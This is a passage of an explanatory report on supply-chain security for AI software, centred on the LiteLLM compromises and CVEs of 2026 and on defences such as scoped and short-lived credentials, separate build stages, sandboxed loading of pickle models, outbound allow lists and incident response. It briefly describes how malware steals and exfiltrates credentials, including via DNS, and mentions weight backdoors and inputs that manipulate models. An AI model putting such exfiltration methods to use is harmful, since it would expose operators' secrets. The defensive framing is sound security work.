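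Keys with narrower permissions interrupt the fourth step. The trainer's key to the inference service could let it submit measurements and receive settings, but not download past requests. A spending cap would also help, because AI keys are themselves a target for thieves. Wang reports that the October attacker, once inside LiteLLM's other internal systems, looked mainly for keys to AI providers. With a cap of $50 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most $150.

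Limiting permissions requires developers to work out what each part of a system needs, and occasionally something fails because they get it wrong. Broad permissions are common because they avoid both problems. In one discussion that Nguyen, Le and Babar collected, a developer warned that the machine-learning tool Keras Tuner used tokens with permission to write to everything. An attacker who compromised one dependency in its pipeline could have taken over the repository and released malicious versions.

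### Short-lived credentials

An expiring credential limits the attacker's time for the fourth step. If it is valid for *L* hours and the attacker first uses it *d* hours after it was issued, the attacker has *L* − *d* hours left, or none if it has already expired. Martin reports that in October the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release. A one-hour credential stolen at the time of the release would have expired by then.

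Attackers who automate the work can be much faster, as the six-minute burst of TanStack releases showed. Malware that is still running can also steal the replacement credential, so short credential lifetimes help most after someone has cut off the malware.

Short-lived credentials add a point of failure, because a service has to issue new ones all day. If that service goes down for two hours, every clinic with one-hour credentials loses access to the inference company at some point. With twelve-hour credentials that expire at staggered times, about one clinic in six would lose access, but a thief could use a stolen credential for up to twelve hours.

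### Separate build stages

A pipeline can run each stage on a fresh machine with only the credentials that stage needs. The trainer's test stage would run the scanners and all 300 packages but hold no credentials. A packaging stage would produce the finished file and its hash. The publishing stage would hold the publishing credential, check the hash and upload the file, without installing any of the packages. A malicious scanner could then search the test machine and find nothing worth sending to the attacker. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline and adopted the principle of limiting what each package can access.

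Separating the packaging and publishing stages doesn't protect the finished file. A malicious package in the packaging stage could alter the trainer, and the publishing stage would then upload the altered file with a matching hash.

Builds also take longer because each stage installs its own packages. Stages that share a cache can contaminate each other, as happened at Ultralytics. If installation takes four minutes and now happens twice, a team that runs 30 builds a day uses two more hours of machine time daily.

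### Loading models and data in a sandbox

Suppose the grip model is available only as a pickle file. The developers could open it once in a virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials, copy out the weights in safetensors format, and delete the virtual machine. Any malicious code would still run, but it couldn't steal credentials or send data out. The output has to be plain numbers and text, because another pickle file could run the attacker's code when the trainer loaded it.

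Datasets need similar treatment. The Hugging Face intruder would have gained far less from reading a worker's files if the worker had held no secrets.

A sandbox does nothing about a backdoor in the weights, and it takes work to build. Nguyen, Le and Babar found that developers proposed sandboxing but seldom adopted it, because of its complexity. In the trainer, for example, the glove's control loop has one millisecond per cycle, and exchanging messages with a sandbox could use up much of that time. The trainer's developers would have to run the grip model outside the loop, between exercises.

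### Limits on outgoing connections

Many networks block unexpected incoming connections but let programs connect out to almost anything. An outbound allow list restricts a program to named destinations. The clinic's copy of the trainer may need only two, the inference company and the developers' update server. Malware on the laptop would fail at the third step because the attacker's server is not on the list, even if its name would fool a person. A backdoor that needs to fetch more programs would also fail.

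Attackers can get around a list of permitted destinations. The fake torchtriton package sent stolen data out through DNS lookups, which a filter for web traffic may not cover. If the list allows a build pipeline to reach GitHub, malware can send stolen keys to the attacker's own GitHub account, and a filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish that account from the developers' account.

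An allow list therefore suits a clinic laptop better than a build pipeline, or an AI gateway that connects to 100 providers. Somebody also has to maintain the list. When a supplier moves its downloads to a new address, installations fail until that person updates it.

Several imperfect controls can work well together. Suppose the allow list stops 80% of thefts, and 75% of the credentials that get out expire before anyone uses them. Only 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, of thefts would then succeed. But this assumes that the controls fail independently. A thief who takes over an administrator account that can both edit the allow list and extend the life of credentials can bypass both controls, much as the owner's token let an attacker bypass LiteLLM's release rules. Using a separate administrator account for each control would make the 5% estimate more believable.

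### Flaws in LiteLLM's own code

An attacker doesn't need a malicious component if the application has a flaw that is easy to exploit. In April 2026, attackers tried to exploit one such flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208. The LiteLLM proxy checks a caller's key by looking it up in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted text from the request directly into the database query. The database could process that text as part of the command, so a caller could change what the query did. The caller didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the key check itself.

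Since version 1.83.7, the proxy has sent the database a query containing a placeholder and passed the caller's text as a separate parameter to fill it. The text can't change the query's structure, so the database only looks for a key that matches the text and finds none.

The first known attack came about 36 hours after GitHub's global database listed the flaw. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. US federal agencies must fix the flaws in that catalogue by set deadlines.

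If the code that checks callers' keys used a database account that could read only those keys, an attacker who exploited the flaw could not use it to read the provider keys stored in the same database. Splitting the accounts would take some redesign, but it would also limit the damage from the next flaw of this kind.

In June, CISA listed a second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, as exploited. LiteLLM can connect AI models to outside tools, and two of its functions let a user preview a tool server before saving it. The user's request could include the command that starts the server, and LiteLLM's proxy ran it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271*, the functions required a valid key but didn't check the user's role, so someone with a low-privilege key could run any command with the proxy's privileges. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity as 8.7 out of 10 and the first affected version as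 1.74.2. Version 1.83.7 fixed both LiteLLM flaws, so teams that delayed that update remained exposed to both.

Requiring a valid key protects less than it appears to. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key at all. Anyone could act as a user on those nearly 290 installations. Another flaw let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the host and then steal cloud credentials. Running the proxy under a restricted account and giving its machine few cloud permissions would reduce what such an attacker gains.

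Version 1.83.0 had already fixed several mistakes in the proxy's access checks. LiteLLM says that any user could change the proxy's settings, again because the code didn't check the user's role. Any user could also get other users' password hashes, and the login page accepted a hash in place of the password.

Outside researchers found many of these problems. LiteLLM learned of CVE-2026-42208 through its bug bounty programme, which pays up to $3,000 for the most serious reports. Attackers are also looking for flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added seven exploited flaws to its catalogue in September, including another in LiteLLM. A listing confirms that attacks took place, but not how many succeeded.

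### What developers of AI projects report

LiteLLM's flaws are mostly familiar programming mistakes, and developers of other AI projects also discuss ordinary software more than models. Nguyen, Le and Babar sampled 753 posts from their collection (368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub) and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of fix. One post could mention several.

| Category | Mentions of problems | Mentions of fixes | Example of a problem |
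|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Loading files in unsafe formats such as pickle |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 | Outdated or malicious packages |
| Models | 164 | 33 | Input that manipulates a model into unintended actions |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Answers that expose private data |

For external tools, the posts contained almost as many fixes as problems. Many were simple fixes, such as upgrading or replacing a package. For models there was one fix for every five problems, and for data one for every thirteen. These ratios are rough, because a fix in one category often solved a problem in another.

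Some developers proposed the controls described above. One suggested that containers for Ollama, a program for running models, should not run with full administrator rights. Others described what happened without such limits when users of the image generator ComfyUI copied a start-up option they did not understand and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet.

The first row of the table overstates the danger from attackers because its largest group, with 325 mentions, consists of incompatible files, frameworks and packages, which usually cause crashes. The researchers included them because their definition of security covers accidents. The full collection is also somewhat inflated, since an automated classifier selected nearly all of it and about 13% of its selections were found on inspection not to concern security. The researchers chose the projects in January 2025, so the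 posts can't show how developers responded to the worms of 2026.

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions cited a CVE number, so a team that watches only the official vulnerability databases would miss nearly all of them, including some early warnings. For example, users posted on GitHub to report the malicious Ultralytics releases.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof can show that a library handles every input within stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tested, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

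In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors never crash from a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a program.

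The RISC-V result doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. More generally, a program proven free of memory errors can still join a caller's text into a database query, skip a role check, or send every key it finds to an attacker. Ruling out CVE-2026-42208 would have required a separate proof that text from a request never changes the structure of a query.

A proof also applies to only one version of the code. Claude had to correct bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so copies without those corrections don't have the proved property. Users still need provenance or a rebuild to know that the file they installed came from the proved source.

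### Responding to a malicious component

Suppose the developers learn that a build of the trainer contains LiteLLM 1.107.0. They should work in this order:

1. **Isolate the affected machines.** The developers disconnect the machines they know about from the network but leave them switched on, because turning a machine off erases its memory. Therapists stop using gloves connected to those laptops, even if the gloves have independent force limits.
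2. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the memory, disks and logs before anyone cleans up. Records of outgoing connections are especially useful, because they may show what left and when.
3. **Find the other affected hosts.** They search their SBOMs, installation logs and the machines themselves, and isolate whatever they find.
4. **Replace every credential within reach.** They do this from a clean machine, so that the malware can't read the new credentials.
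5. **Rebuild.** They set up each machine again from a trusted image and install a safe version of the trainer.

The search in the third step can go wrong if it relies on version numbers. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI projects often use irregular version labels, which many vulnerability tools misread. For instance, a tool that reads only the first three numbers of LiteLLM's 1.83.10-stable.patch.3 would confuse it with the unpatched 1.83.10. Searching for file hashes avoids this. After the March attack, CircleCI's *Reminder* also told users to look for the leftover start-up file and for connections to the attackers' domain.

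Replacing credentials can take longer than anything else. If 31 machines each have four credentials of their own and share another ten, there are 134 to replace. At ten minutes each, that is about 22 hours of work, or about five and a half hours for four people working at once. The October attacker was using stolen credentials sooner than that, so the team should start with the ones that can create other credentials or change permissions.

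Credentials copied into logs are easy to overlook. Before a fix in March, a LiteLLM fault could copy callers' keys into usage logs and monitoring records, where an intruder with access to the logs could read them. The team should also try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. That test would have exposed LiteLLM's failure to revoke its master key in May.

Removing the package does not stop any of the later steps of the theft, because the attacker already has copies of the credentials, which work from any computer. Uninstalling LiteLLM would also have left behind the March malware's background service and the containers it had placed on other machines. That is why *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* told October's victims to replace every secret the host could reach.

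Many organisations may still need to do this work. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The exposed credentials were not necessarily used, but an organisation that only uninstalled the package has no good way to rule out misuse.

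### Private early fixes

Publishing a fix for a flaw in LiteLLM's code can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can now ask an AI model to compare the old and new versions. LiteLLM (2026) therefore assumes that attacks now follow the release of a fix, rather than the advisory as they used to, which is why it has a private registry.

The company tested this from 6 to 27 October with a flaw that let outsiders become administrators of the proxy. In some configurations, they could also run code on its host. Customers with an enterprise licence could download corrected versions from a temporary private registry. LiteLLM judged the trial a success because customers had time to update before attackers had the details.

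The trial took a lot of work, though. Engineers had to build, test and publish each release twice, and they spent most of the three weeks adapting fixes for older versions. Reaching every customer and checking that they had updated was harder than running the registry, and the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. The trial also overlapped with the malicious release of 21 October. Wang says fixes for older versions were one reason the approval rule was relaxed that week, so the trial may have contributed to it.

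The main objection is that free users remain exposed while paying customers are safe. Even without a private period, free users would have to race attackers to update once the fix became public. The private period adds time when they can't install a fix, which harms them if an attacker discovers the flaw independently or learns of it from a customer. If 200 customers each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the corrected version, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. LiteLLM also kept publishing uncorrected public versions during the trial, so anyone with both versions could have compared them to find the fix.

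October's trial couldn't test this objection because the flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence, so the delay didn't put free users at risk. The fixes from Trail of Bits' review will be a harder test of the policy. LiteLLM plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws privately first, and some of those flaws may affect all users.

Free users may also have fewer other defences. Hurier found in *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one* that most of the controls a company's platform team would need next require a paid licence. When it announced the permanent registry, LiteLLM said it was still evaluating how to support free users.

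Private fixes are easier to justify when the delay is short and anyone who runs an exposed proxy can apply for access, though wider access makes a leak more likely. Free users can keep their proxies off the public internet, which would stop outsiders from exploiting a flaw like October's even before the users knew about it.
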